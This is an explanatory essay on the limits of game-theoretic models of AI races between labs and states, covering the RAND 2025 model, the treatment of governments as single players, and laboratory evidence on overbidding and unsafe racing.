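# Methodological limits of formal models of AI races

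## What an AI race model contains and how it reaches policy

An AI race model is a formal model in which two or more developers or states choose how fast and how carefully to develop advanced AI. Most such models use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most or all human cognitive work, or superintelligence, an AI far better than people at that work. The worry behind the models is that a company or government that would prefer to be careful will cut corners because it expects its rival to do so.

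Game theory came into security policy after the Second World War. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, then recruited mathematicians to think scientifically about military strategy. Scholars later applied the same tools to arms races and nuclear deterrence, and over the past decade to AI. Some papers on AI races now address governments directly. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the contest between the United States and China for RAND. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used another model to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. Such models fit on a page or two, so a reader can check every step, but their conclusions depend heavily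 on each simplification.

### The parts

Every race model specifies players and the choices each can make. Roussel and colleagues model two states, reasoning that very few countries have the computing power and talent for superintelligence. Other models use companies as players or allow any number of competitors. Roussel and colleagues allow only two choices, pause or race, because they think governments decide in coarse steps. In the older racing-to-the-precipice model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, each competitor picks a safety level from 0 to 1, choosing more safety slows it down, and the competitor with the highest score wins.

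The modeller represents the prize as payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player. Sometimes only the order of these numbers matters. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum tell readers not to put much weight on the figures in their payoff table beyond the ranking. When outcomes depend on chance, the size of the numbers matters too, because players compare expected payoffs. A player calculates an expected payoff by multiplying each outcome's payoff by its probability and adding up the results.

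An AI race model needs a rule that determines the winner from the players' choices. Economists call a game a contest when players spend effort they cannot recover to raise their chance of winning a prize. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya set out the usual rules in *Contest Functions*. In an all-pay auction, the player with the highest effort is certain to win. In the simplest Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, a player's chance of winning equals its share of total effort.

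If one lab puts in 60 units of effort and another 40, the first always wins under the all-pay rule and wins 60% of the time under the simple Tullock rule. Both rules belong to a family in which each effort is raised to a power μ and a lab's chance of winning is its share of the total. The simple Tullock contest has μ = 1. The first lab's chance rises to 69% at μ = 2 and about 98% at μ = 10, and as μ grows without limit the rule becomes the all-pay auction. Jia and colleagues interpret μ as a measure of noise, with luck mattering more at lower values. The choice of μ matters in a race model because, if a slight lead decides the outcome, a developer level with its rival can gain a great deal from a slight cut in safety.

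Race models differ from ordinary contests by including a chance of catastrophe, and modellers disagree about who causes it and who suffers. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip safety move faster and avoid its cost, and they alone bear the risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the winner's level of care determines the chance of a disaster that would harm everybody.

Models differ in whether players choose once and simultaneously, one after the other, or again in every round until one reaches the goal. The modeller must also specify what the players know about their own progress, their rival's progress and the danger.

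The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for every player. A game can also have several equilibria, and the definition does not determine which one real players will reach.

### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

Much of the argument about AI races is over which of two simple games they resemble. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, racing is each player's best choice whatever the other does, though both would do better if both held back. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at RAND in 1950, and the story about two prisoners deciding whether to confess came slightly later. A player who defects (races) alone gets the temptation payoff (T), and a player who cooperates (holds back) alone gets the sucker's payoff (S). Each player gets the reward (R) if both cooperate and the punishment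 (P) if both defect. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S.

Raising R above T turns the game into a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the encyclopedia's version, the stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who tries for the stag alone gets 0. Each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, so the game has two equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one where they hunt the stag. They may still not reach it, because a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to make either choice expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare.

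The choice of game matters because it affects which policy a model supports. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the rival does, so a promise of restraint is worth little. The popular argument that "if we don't build it, they will" has this structure, as a forum post called *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) instead describe the pursuit of superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt, and so conclude that cooperation is strategically sound.

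### The baseline game

A race small enough to work out by hand, here called the baseline game, shows how the parts of a model fit together. Its figures are invented for illustration.

Two developers each choose Careful or Fast. The winner gets 100 and the loser 0, and a catastrophe leaves both with 0. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if the winner was careful and 30% if it was fast. Developers who make the same choice each win half the time, and a fast developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. (A Tullock contest gives the same odds if Fast counts as four times the effort of Careful.)

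The payoffs follow by multiplying the chance of winning, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the prize:

- Both careful: 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45 each.
- Both fast: 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35 each.
- One fast, one careful: 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56 for the fast developer and 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 18 for the careful one.

| | Rival is Careful | Rival is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 45 | 18 |
| **Fast** | 56 | 35 |

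Fast earns 56 instead of 45 against a careful rival, and 35 instead of 18 against a fast one. Both developers therefore choose Fast and earn 35 each, although each would have earned 45 if both had been careful. Their choices also raise the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 30%. The payoff ranking 56 > 45 > 35 > 18 makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

A developer's payoff is 0 if it loses the race and 0 if a catastrophe occurs, so it has no more reason to avoid catastrophe than to avoid losing. Roussel and colleagues give loss of control a separate penalty, which may exceed the value of a safe win, because they think a state could fear catastrophe more than a rival's supremacy. The table also omits payoffs for anyone outside the race, although a catastrophe would be unlikely to harm only the two developers.

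### RAND's 2025 model

Abraham and colleagues use a similar structure with variables instead of numbers. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which diverts resources from reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first (the first mover) receives A. The other (the second mover) receives B, which is also positive because that country can adopt the technology once it exists. If only one country accelerates, the other develops AGI first with probability x, which is less than one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the harm from misuse for new weapons, loss of control over the AI and instability between great powers.

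The model assumes that the countries choose once and simultaneously, neither knowing the other's choice. It takes it as certain that exactly one of them will develop AGI. It also assumes that both have the same information, and therefore the same view of the benefits and dangers, and that their payoffs are symmetrical. Because it assumes that governments steer their companies, it leaves out the tactics of individual firms.

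The table gives one country's expected payoff in each case. The last two columns use A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, with a low and a high cost. These sample values are not in the RAND report.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | c = 10 | c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 74 | 54 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 26 | 6 |
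| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 | 30 |

If a country's rival has accelerated, the country incurs the cost c whatever it does, so c doesn't affect its choice, and accelerating gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 24 with the sample values. If the rival has stayed at baseline, accelerating brings the same gain but also triggers the cost. When c is below 24, accelerating is the better choice in both cases, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is above 24, each country does best by matching its rival's choice. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the payoff ranking of a stag hunt.

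Their title names only the prisoner's dilemma, but the model can produce either game, and the dilemma ends at a lower value of c than their policy discussion suggests. They write there that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if both judge that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. Read plainly, that compares c with the whole advantage of being first, A − B. In the formula, the dilemma ends once c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always less than half that advantage. With the sample values, A − B is 80, and a c of 30 is enough to end the dilemma.

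A country can still have reason to race after the dilemma ends. At c = 30, a country that thinks its rival is equally likely to accelerate or not expects a payoff of 42 from accelerating and 33 from restraint. The formulas imply that, with those odds, restraint has the higher expected payoff only when c exceeds 48, twice the dividing line.

Since governments revise their plans, Abraham and colleagues also build a version in rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress: C each if both stay at baseline, D each if both accelerate, F for a country that accelerates alone and E for the one it leaves behind. With probability 1 − p AGI arrives, the payoffs in the table fall due, and the game is over. If each country must pick one pace and keep it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

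((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With the sample values and c = 10, the bracket equals 14. Joint restraint must then yield about 1.6 more per round than sprinting alone if the chance of no AGI in a given round is 90%, and 14 more if the chance is 50%. Expecting AGI late therefore helps cooperation a good deal. But whenever the bracket is positive, joint restraint must still yield a country more before AGI arrives than sprinting alone would, and a country that sprints might well earn more in that period because it has better products to sell.

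The condition is easier to meet if the countries can react to each other. Under a grim trigger strategy, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If p is close enough to 1, restraint then lasts as long as C exceeds D, even if the one-off temptation F is large. C exceeds D when each country does better in the interim if both hold back than if both accelerate.

Oddly, the probability p in this version is the same whatever the countries do, so acceleration affects which country reaches AGI first but not how soon one does. Abraham and colleagues list the constant p among their simplifications, but because accumulating knowledge might make AGI more likely over time, not because acceleration might.

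The paper acknowledges many limitations. The second mover might gain more than the first. Acceleration might cause minor accidents and a public backlash that costs a country its lead. One country might value first place more than the other, or be better at pushing the risks onto others, and two countries accelerating might be more dangerous than one. AGI might never arrive. Governments act at different times, keep secrets and draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and more than two actors are involved, including private firms. According to the paper, any of these could alter the game. An appendix considers some other cases, such as one in which the slower country is more likely to win, but sets them aside as unrealistic. It does not work out which of the listed limitations would overturn the main result.

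### How neutral is it?

Abraham and colleagues describe the model as "mathematically neutral" and say it offers policymakers an objective way to discuss the race. This is fair in one respect, because they never assign values to A, B, c or x. Two officials who disagree about the danger of AGI can therefore use the same model and express their disagreement as different values of c.

In the RAND model, however, one result holds whatever the value of c. Because c falls on both countries as soon as either accelerates, a country facing an accelerating rival gains no safety by holding back, so its best response is to accelerate too. Roussel and colleagues instead make the danger depend on how careful the winner is. In their model, pausing while the rival races lowers a state's chance of winning but keeps some chance that a careful developer gets there first, and a state that fears catastrophe enough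 will pause. For two evenly matched states, with everything going to the winner and the lower of the two uncertainty levels they plot, their formulas put the threshold at the point where loss of control is about nine times as bad as a safe win is good, which is a demanding condition. The RAND model has no such threshold because it assumes that either country's acceleration triggers the full cost for both, and that assumption does not come from measurement.

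### From model to advice

In December 2025, RAND publicised the report in its newsletter for "policy people". The item, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2025), presented the study as help for policymakers whose decisions could affect national security. The premise behind the letter A had already reached Congress. In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might bring a significant first-mover advantage through the sudden emergence of a "decisive wonder weapon" (The Washington Times, 2025). Abraham and colleagues cite Mitre's work when they describe the first mover's military advantage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND series of games on the same two countries, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. It finds that wonder weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes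 make the dilemma worse, and it finds openings for cooperation only after adding cumulative existential risks.

Papers use AI race models to explain, predict and recommend, often within a few pages, and each use needs different support. Abraham and colleagues explain when they show how two countries can get stuck in a position that neither can leave on its own, though both would like to leave together. This kind of explanation needs a coherent and recognisable mechanism, and the model can work rather like a fable. They predict when they suggest that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until somebody designs coordination mechanisms. That prediction depends on the real value of c, which they do not estimate.

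Roussel and colleagues are more guarded at first, saying that their framework identifies which outcomes are stable but doesn't predict what a rival will do. They then argue from polls, open letters and government summits that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, which makes a stable moratorium more plausible. This evidence shows at most that the perceived harm is rising, not how large it is. A poll in which 61% of Americans see AI as a risk to humanity cannot show whether a government rates that risk at twice the value of winning or at nine times.

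Recommending a policy requires still more, because the advice has to work in the game the players are actually in. Abraham and colleagues urge the United States and China to develop ways of sharing information and verifying each other's commitments. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma this would achieve nothing, because a country that knows its rival is holding back still does best by racing. In the baseline game, for example, it gets 56 by racing and 45 by holding back. In the coordination game, these measures would give the two countries the assurance about each other that they lack, and in the repeated game verification lets them detect and punish a breach. Abraham and colleagues recommend the measures for those two cases, so an official acting on the advice still has to judge whether c lies above or below the line.

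## Treating a state or a company as one rational player

Asking whether c lies above or below that line assumes that the country has a single c. RAND's model gives each country one, and Roussel and colleagues likewise give each state one view of how bad a loss of control would be. In a real government, the defence ministry, the intelligence services and the head of government may each hold a different view, as may a company's founders, safety researchers and investors.

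### What the assumption requires

In game theory, a player is rational if it meets three conditions. First, it ranks outcomes in a stable order, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. When chance affects the outcome, the ranking must also be precise enough to express as numbers. Second, the probabilities it assigns add up, and it revises them sensibly when it learns something. Third, it picks the option with the highest expected payoff. A rational player need not be wise or kind, so a government that cares more about prestige than survival can meet all three conditions.

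The payoffs in the baseline game make sense only if each developer has such a ranking. Laboratory experiments show that individuals often break these conditions, but a group can break the first even when every member meets all three.

### A government without a ranking

Suppose, as an invented illustration, that three equally powerful factions in a government must choose between racing, a treaty and a unilateral pause.

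| Faction | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | Race | Treaty | Pause |
| Diplomats | Treaty | Pause | Race |
| Treaty sceptics | Pause | Race | Treaty |

The sceptics would most like a pause, but they think a treaty the rival secretly breaks is worse than an open race. Each faction's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Hawks and sceptics prefer racing to a treaty, hawks and diplomats prefer a treaty to a pause, and diplomats and sceptics prefer a pause to racing. No set of payoffs fits this government, because racing would need a higher payoff than a treaty, a treaty a higher payoff than a pause, and a pause a higher payoff than racing.

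The decision then depends on the order of the votes. If the government first votes between racing and a treaty, racing wins and then loses to a pause. If it first votes between a treaty and a pause, the treaty wins and then loses to racing. An outside observer who saw the policy change from one year to the next might conclude that the country's preferences had changed, although no faction had changed its mind.

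Cycles like this arise only under certain conditions. If the sceptics disliked racing most, and so ranked the options pause, treaty, race, the treaty would beat both alternatives and the government would have a consistent ranking. A cycle also needs at least three options, so a model that allows only "pause" and "race" rules out cycles in the choice of policy, but only because it omits the treaty.

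A more ordinary difficulty is that factions may disagree about the size of the danger. In the RAND model with the earlier sample values, the prisoner's dilemma ends once c exceeds 24. Suppose three agencies put c at 10, 20 and 60. If the government averages their estimates, c is 30, and the country will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same. If the agencies vote, two of the three want to accelerate whatever the rival does, and the country is in a prisoner's dilemma. If the most worried agency can veto acceleration, the country holds back even when it thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will accelerate.

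Under majority rule, this government behaves like a single player with c equal to the middle estimate, 20. Treating it as one player is harmless in that case, but the right value of c depends on how the government makes decisions as well as on how dangerous AI is.

### Routines and bargaining

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by the political scientist Graham Allison (1968), is the classic criticism of treating a state as a single actor. Allison observed that most explanations of foreign policy gave a nation one set of goals, one set of perceived alternatives and one estimate of the consequences, an approach he called Model I. According to this model, the United States blockaded Cuba in October 1962 because its leaders compared six courses of action and chose the best one, a middle way between doing nothing and attacking.

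Allison's Model II replaces the single player with a loose alliance of organisations that follow standard procedures. Leaders can disturb these routines but can't fully control them, so the best way to predict what a government will do tomorrow is to look at what its organisations are doing today. President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured a precise air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Air Force told him that it could promise no more than 90% effectiveness. It had drawn up a much larger attack, partly because it classed the missiles as mobile. Civilian experts later found that moving and reassembling one took six days, but by then the blockade was under way. The Air Force's routines had therefore removed an option before Kennedy made what a single-player model would treat as a rational choice.

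In Model III, leaders with different goals and powers bargain, and the outcome may be one that none of them intended. For example, ten days passed between the decision to photograph western Cuba and the successful flight, while the State Department pressed for less risky methods and the CIA and the Air Force argued about whose pilots should fly.

Allison pieced some of this together from newspapers and memoirs, and he admits that parts of his account of the blockade are speculative. In his review *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein argues that the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the original's conceptual problems.

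The general point matters for AI race models even if some of the history is wrong. For example, the grim trigger strategy in RAND's repeated game requires a country to notice that its rival has accelerated and then change its own pace. In September 1962, a CIA agent's report of seeing a missile took nine days to reach the agency's headquarters, and Allison thought that delay normal. An organisation may also have no plan ready for speeding up or slowing down, whatever its leaders decide.

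### The arguments of 2026

In July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early list of 1,171 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down but did not call for a slowdown to begin.

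The AI company employees' letter is weak evidence that staff are rebelling against their employers, and so that a company isn't one player. Senior executives signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic responded warmly, while Meta declined to comment, as Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. A perfectly unified company in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome tools that hold back both itself and its rivals. The signatories give much the same reason, that competition stops any company or country from slowing alone.

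People who signed the letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI disagree about how good joint restraint would be, which a race model fixes in advance with one number. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because a planned approach was better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI lab Thinking Machines, would rather the labs designed the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that by default it suits individual companies and countries to go as fast as possible, even if that is bad for humanity, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. An employee who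 thinks this is weighing at least two sets of payoffs. The signatories volunteered, so we can't infer from their views what a typical employee thinks.

Staff objections can also affect what a company does. In late September, OpenAI said it had delayed its latest model because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The delay could be a result of the bargaining Allison describes, but it could equally be the choice of a single rational player that learned from its researchers that the risk was higher than it had thought. Outsiders can't easily tell which.

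The division between the companies and the White House is clearer. On 12 September Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. President Trump dismissed their concerns as a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI and said that the race with China would have a winner and a loser, with no second place. In RAND's terms, Trump's c is small and his B, the value of coming second, is about zero. With the other sample values unchanged, a B of zero raises the c needed to end the dilemma from 24 to 30. The executives presumably have a much larger c. Anyone who models the United States as one player has to choose between Trump's values and the executives', or combine them.

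The companies also disagree with one another. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, thinks the risks are overblown. Nvidia sells to many of the competitors, so it can profit from the race itself. No player in the models described so far is in that position.

The government's actions have also been hard to explain as those of a single player. In June 2026, Trump signed an order letting companies decide whether to submit new models for official review. That same month, the White House used export control law to ban two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. A unified player might do both if it wanted speed everywhere except where it saw a specific threat. In September, the United States agreed with China to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, and Trump then said he hadn't wanted to do anything because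 his country was leading. This looks like Model III, since the most powerful participant says he didn't want the policy. But leaders play down concessions after making them, so his remark isn't conclusive.

In Congress, Ro Khanna, a Democrat, called for a full pause on self-improving AI, while Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, warned that rushed regulation could help China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. People with some influence over American policy therefore disagree about whether to race at all. This isn't enough to establish a voting cycle, which would require knowing how each faction ranks all the options.

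### In defence of the single player

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of such assumptions in 1953, arguing that economists should judge a theory by its predictions rather than the realism of its assumptions. An expert billiards player doesn't calculate angles, but plays as if he did. Similarly, companies may behave as if they maximised profit because those that stray too far from doing so go out of business.

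This defence works fairly well for AI companies, which need customers and investors. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, explained the executives' appeal for a slowdown without referring to divisions inside their companies. He suspected that they wanted rules that would protect them from newer rivals, and pointed to their legal liability if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. The defence is weaker for two states racing once towards AGI, because nothing eliminates a state that plays badly before the race is over. It also fails unless the modeller fixes the payoffs before looking at the behaviour. Allison noticed that Model I analysts reason backwards from an action to whatever goal would make it sensible, and with enough freedom to do this they can explain anything.

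Treating a state as one player keeps a model simple, and Allison himself called the unitary state a productive shorthand. A game between two players with two choices each needs eight payoffs. If each country is split into three factions with two choices each, there are six players and 64 combinations of choices, so the modeller needs 384 payoffs and a rule for turning each country's three choices into a national policy. Hardly anyone could check such a model or say where its numbers came from.

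Evolutionary models also treat each team as a single player, but they do not assume it reasons about its choices. In Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), which builds on the model in *To regulate or not*, each team either always follows safety precautions or never does. Teams copy one another instead of calculating a best response, and strategies that earn more spread through the population.

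Suppose that unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast, that a disaster costs an unsafe winner everything, and that a disaster happens half the time. If the prize is worth 1 and is close enough that earnings along the way hardly matter, two safe teams earn 0.5 each per unit of development time. An unsafe team earns 0.75 against a safe one, which gets almost nothing, and two unsafe teams earn 0.375 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, although no player has reasoned its way into it. Cimpeanu and colleagues give the general condition. With this speed advantage, unsafe development spreads even though everyone would be better off with safety whenever the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. (A model with two further strategies, which respond to what the rival does, roughly reproduced how people played in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*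 (2026).)

The same paper shows that the pattern of contacts can matter more than reasoning. The dilemma looks much the same whether every team competes with all the others or only with its neighbours on a grid. When a few teams have very many connections and most have few, unsafe behaviour is less common under almost all the conditions tested. But copying is a more plausible assumption for a simulated population of 100 or 1,000 teams than for two superpowers or a handful of leading labs. These models also drop the assumption of rationality but still treat each team as a single player with one strategy and one payoff.

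Another approach is to include doubt about rationality in the model. Each player thinks that its rival may be an irrational "type" that follows a fixed rule whatever the payoffs. In the RAND game with c at 30, each country would rather hold back if the other does. If a country believes there is a chance q that its rival will accelerate no matter what, and that otherwise the rival will hold back, its expected payoff is 60 − 54q from holding back and 54 − 24q from accelerating. Accelerating becomes the better choice once q is above 20%, so two sensible countries that would both prefer restraint can end up racing because each suspects the other might be reckless.

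If c were 10, the doubt would make no difference, because accelerating would be best anyway. Economists have begun to apply this idea to companies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) mention their separate paper on how beliefs about an opponent's rationality affect a two-firm research race.

### Which results survive a divided player

If every faction with a say prefers to race whatever the rival does, the government will race under almost any method of combining their views. Under majority rule, it will race if most factions have that preference. Simple copying can also lead developers into a dangerous race they would all rather avoid, so this basic warning of the race models doesn't depend on states or companies being single rational minds.

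Exact thresholds are much more fragile. The value of 24 in the RAND example, like the threshold in Roussel and colleagues' model, is a measure of how much danger the player must see. When the player is divided, the threshold applies to whoever makes the final decision. Many of the people who answered the polls and signed the open letters that Roussel and colleagues cite don't make that decision. In September 2026, several chief executives and some members of Congress wanted a slowdown, but the president refused.

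Divisions within a state or company can make cooperation harder or easier. A state may learn that its rival's current leaders want restraint, but that may change after an election, and a company's promise doesn't bind its government. To an outsider, a divided government looks much like the possibly reckless rival in the example above. But Allison thought that the American and Soviet leaders understood each other's fear of nuclear war better than their own subordinates did, and he saw private communication between them as the most promising way out of a crisis. A model with one player per country cannot represent such an alliance. Fudenberg and Koh find that two profit-maximising firms can sustain a slower pace if the risk of disaster is high enough, and they note that this would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. Employees who do care could move a firm in that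 direction if they have some say in its decisions.

Some policies can be assessed only by modelling governments and companies as separate players. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND essay collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies would join because governments would pay more for compliant products, and because they could lose access to valuable markets if they stayed out. Abraham and colleagues' model can't be used to judge whether this would work, because it assumes that governments simply steer their companies and gives the companies no interests of their own.

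## How people behave in experimental contests and races

A company or state may not choose its equilibrium strategy, even if it acts as a single player with clear goals. In laboratory contests, people usually spend more than game theory predicts, and sometimes more than the prize is worth. If AI developers behave the same way, models that assume equilibrium play will underestimate how hard they race.

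### The dollar auction

Martin Shubik described a famous example in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing. Suppose A has bid 95 cents and B has bid a dollar. A loses 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 and winning (*Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game*, Conversable Economist blog, 2011). B then has the same reason to bid again, and no rule stops the bidding from passing two or three dollars.

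Raising the bid can be reasonable for A. The new bid costs another 10 cents and wins a dollar if B gives up, so it is worth making if A thinks the chance of that is above 10%. The first 95 cents don't affect this calculation because A has to pay them either way. People can therefore escalate without committing the sunk-cost fallacy of continuing because of what they have already spent.

Shubik's evidence came from parties. He recommended a large crowd and thought "the best time is during a party when spirits are high". According to Conversable Economist, he reported total payments of three to five dollars for a single dollar.

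Players who reasoned through the whole game would not pay that much. *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (O'Neill, 1986) derives the best strategy for two players with limited budgets who bid in steps of 5 cents. Suppose each has $2.50. A bid of $2.50 ends the auction, because the rival can't top it. A player who has already bid $1.55 can raise to $2.50 and win the dollar for another 95 cents, so the rival should expect that and give up. A bid of $1.55 therefore wins. By the same logic, a player who has bid 60 cents would go to $1.55 if challenged, so a bid of 60 cents wins too. The first bidder should open at 60 cents and the other should stay out.

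*Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) analyses the game in its original form and finds equilibria in which two bidders escalate until they have used up everything they could have gained. Contrary to Shubik's conjecture, however, no equilibrium gives the auctioneer more than a dollar on average. Equilibrium play therefore can't explain typical payments of three to five dollars.

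### Bidding more than the prize is worth

Controlled experiments support the same conclusion as party games, which are poor evidence on their own. Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006), in *All-pay auctions*, put 120 economics students into groups of 4, 8 or 12 and auctioned 100 points, worth about $1.35, in each of ten rounds. All bidders paid their own bids, whether they won or lost.

In equilibrium, the bids in a round total 100 points on average and exceed that about half the time. The students' bids totaled more than 100 in 141 of the 150 rounds. Over the whole experiment, 102 students lost money, 14 broke even and four made a tiny profit, although anyone could have avoided a loss by bidding zero every time.

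Repetition reduced overbidding but did not eliminate it. Groups of 12 paid 490 points on average in the first round and 240 in the tenth, while groups of four went from 250 to 205. Overbidding fell in the larger groups mostly because people stopped bidding. By the last round, only three to five students per group were still bidding, regardless of group size. Equilibrium theory predicted the dropping out well. In groups of 12, it implies that 63% of players will bid close to zero, and 66% did. But it underestimated how much the remaining students would bid.

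*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviews 30 experiments on Tullock contests, in which the highest bidder is the most likely to win but not certain to. Of these, 28 found significant overbidding, and the median excess over the equilibrium prediction was 72%. In the simplest two-player contest, each player spends a quarter of the prize in equilibrium, leaving a joint profit of half the prize. If both overspend by 72%, each spends 43% of the prize and their joint profit falls to 14% of it.

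The excess effort depends on the kind of contest, so a modeller can't just add 72% to the effort in an AI race model. *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015) found overbidding in most all-pay auctions too. But in rank-order tournaments, where people compete on output that depends on both effort and luck, average effort is usually close to the prediction.

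### Why people overbid

One explanation for overbidding is that people enjoy winning. Another is that they care about doing better than their rivals. Both fit the same data. In a two-player Tullock contest for a prize V, the equilibrium bid is V/4. If winning is worth an extra w to each player, the bid rises to (V + w)/4. If each player instead subtracts a fraction s of the rival's payoff from its own, the bid rises to (1 + s)V/4. A w of 0.72V and an s of 0.72 both produce 72% overbidding.

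Offering a prize worth nothing can help show whether people bid because they enjoy winning or because they care about relative payoffs, since only those who enjoy winning should bid for it. In an experiment Sheremeta published in 2010, about 40% of subjects bid for such a prize. Some people evidently like winning, though a few may have bid because they thought the experimenter expected it.

If the thrill of winning is worth a fixed dollar or two to a contestant, it would be trivial in a race for a trillion-dollar market, whereas a concern with relative payoffs grows in proportion to the prize. Experiments with small prizes therefore may not show which motive would matter most in an AI race.

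Mistakes can also raise bids on average. Nobody can bid below zero, and the equilibrium bid is often near the bottom of the range, so there is more room to err upwards. Gneezy and Smorodinsky tested a version of this idea, the logit equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often than worse ones. It could explain the early rounds if choices were assumed to be very noisy. But it also implied that larger groups would keep paying more in total, and by the tenth round they no longer did.

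Sunk costs can't explain the first-round bids, since nobody had spent anything yet. They might matter later if students tried to win back what they had lost, but total bids fell with experience. Sunk costs could matter more in the dollar auction because players bid repeatedly for the same prize, much as AI developers spend year after year on the same goal.

*Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents* examines regret as another possible explanation for overbidding by changing what players learn after each contest. It also cites evidence that when bidders know how much they value the prize but not how much their rivals do, the overbidding comes from those who value it most. This would be a bad sign for AI, because the founders of AGI companies presumably value AGI more than most people do.

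### An AI race in the laboratory

These contests contain no danger, so they can't show whether competition makes people take risks. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han added danger in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company in a technological race and in every round chose SAFE or UNSAFE development without seeing the rival's current choice.

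Choosing SAFE moved a player forward one step, and choosing UNSAFE moved them one and a half. In each round, two SAFE players earned 1 unit each and two UNSAFE players earned 2 each. When one chose each, the UNSAFE player earned 2.4 and the SAFE player 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so nobody could plan for the last round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units (£2), which tied players shared.

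Only a winner or tied winner risked a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum risk for each pair at 10%, 60% or 90%. The chance of a setback was this maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen UNSAFE. With a maximum of 90%, for example, a winner who chose UNSAFE in six of nine rounds had a 60% chance of getting nothing.

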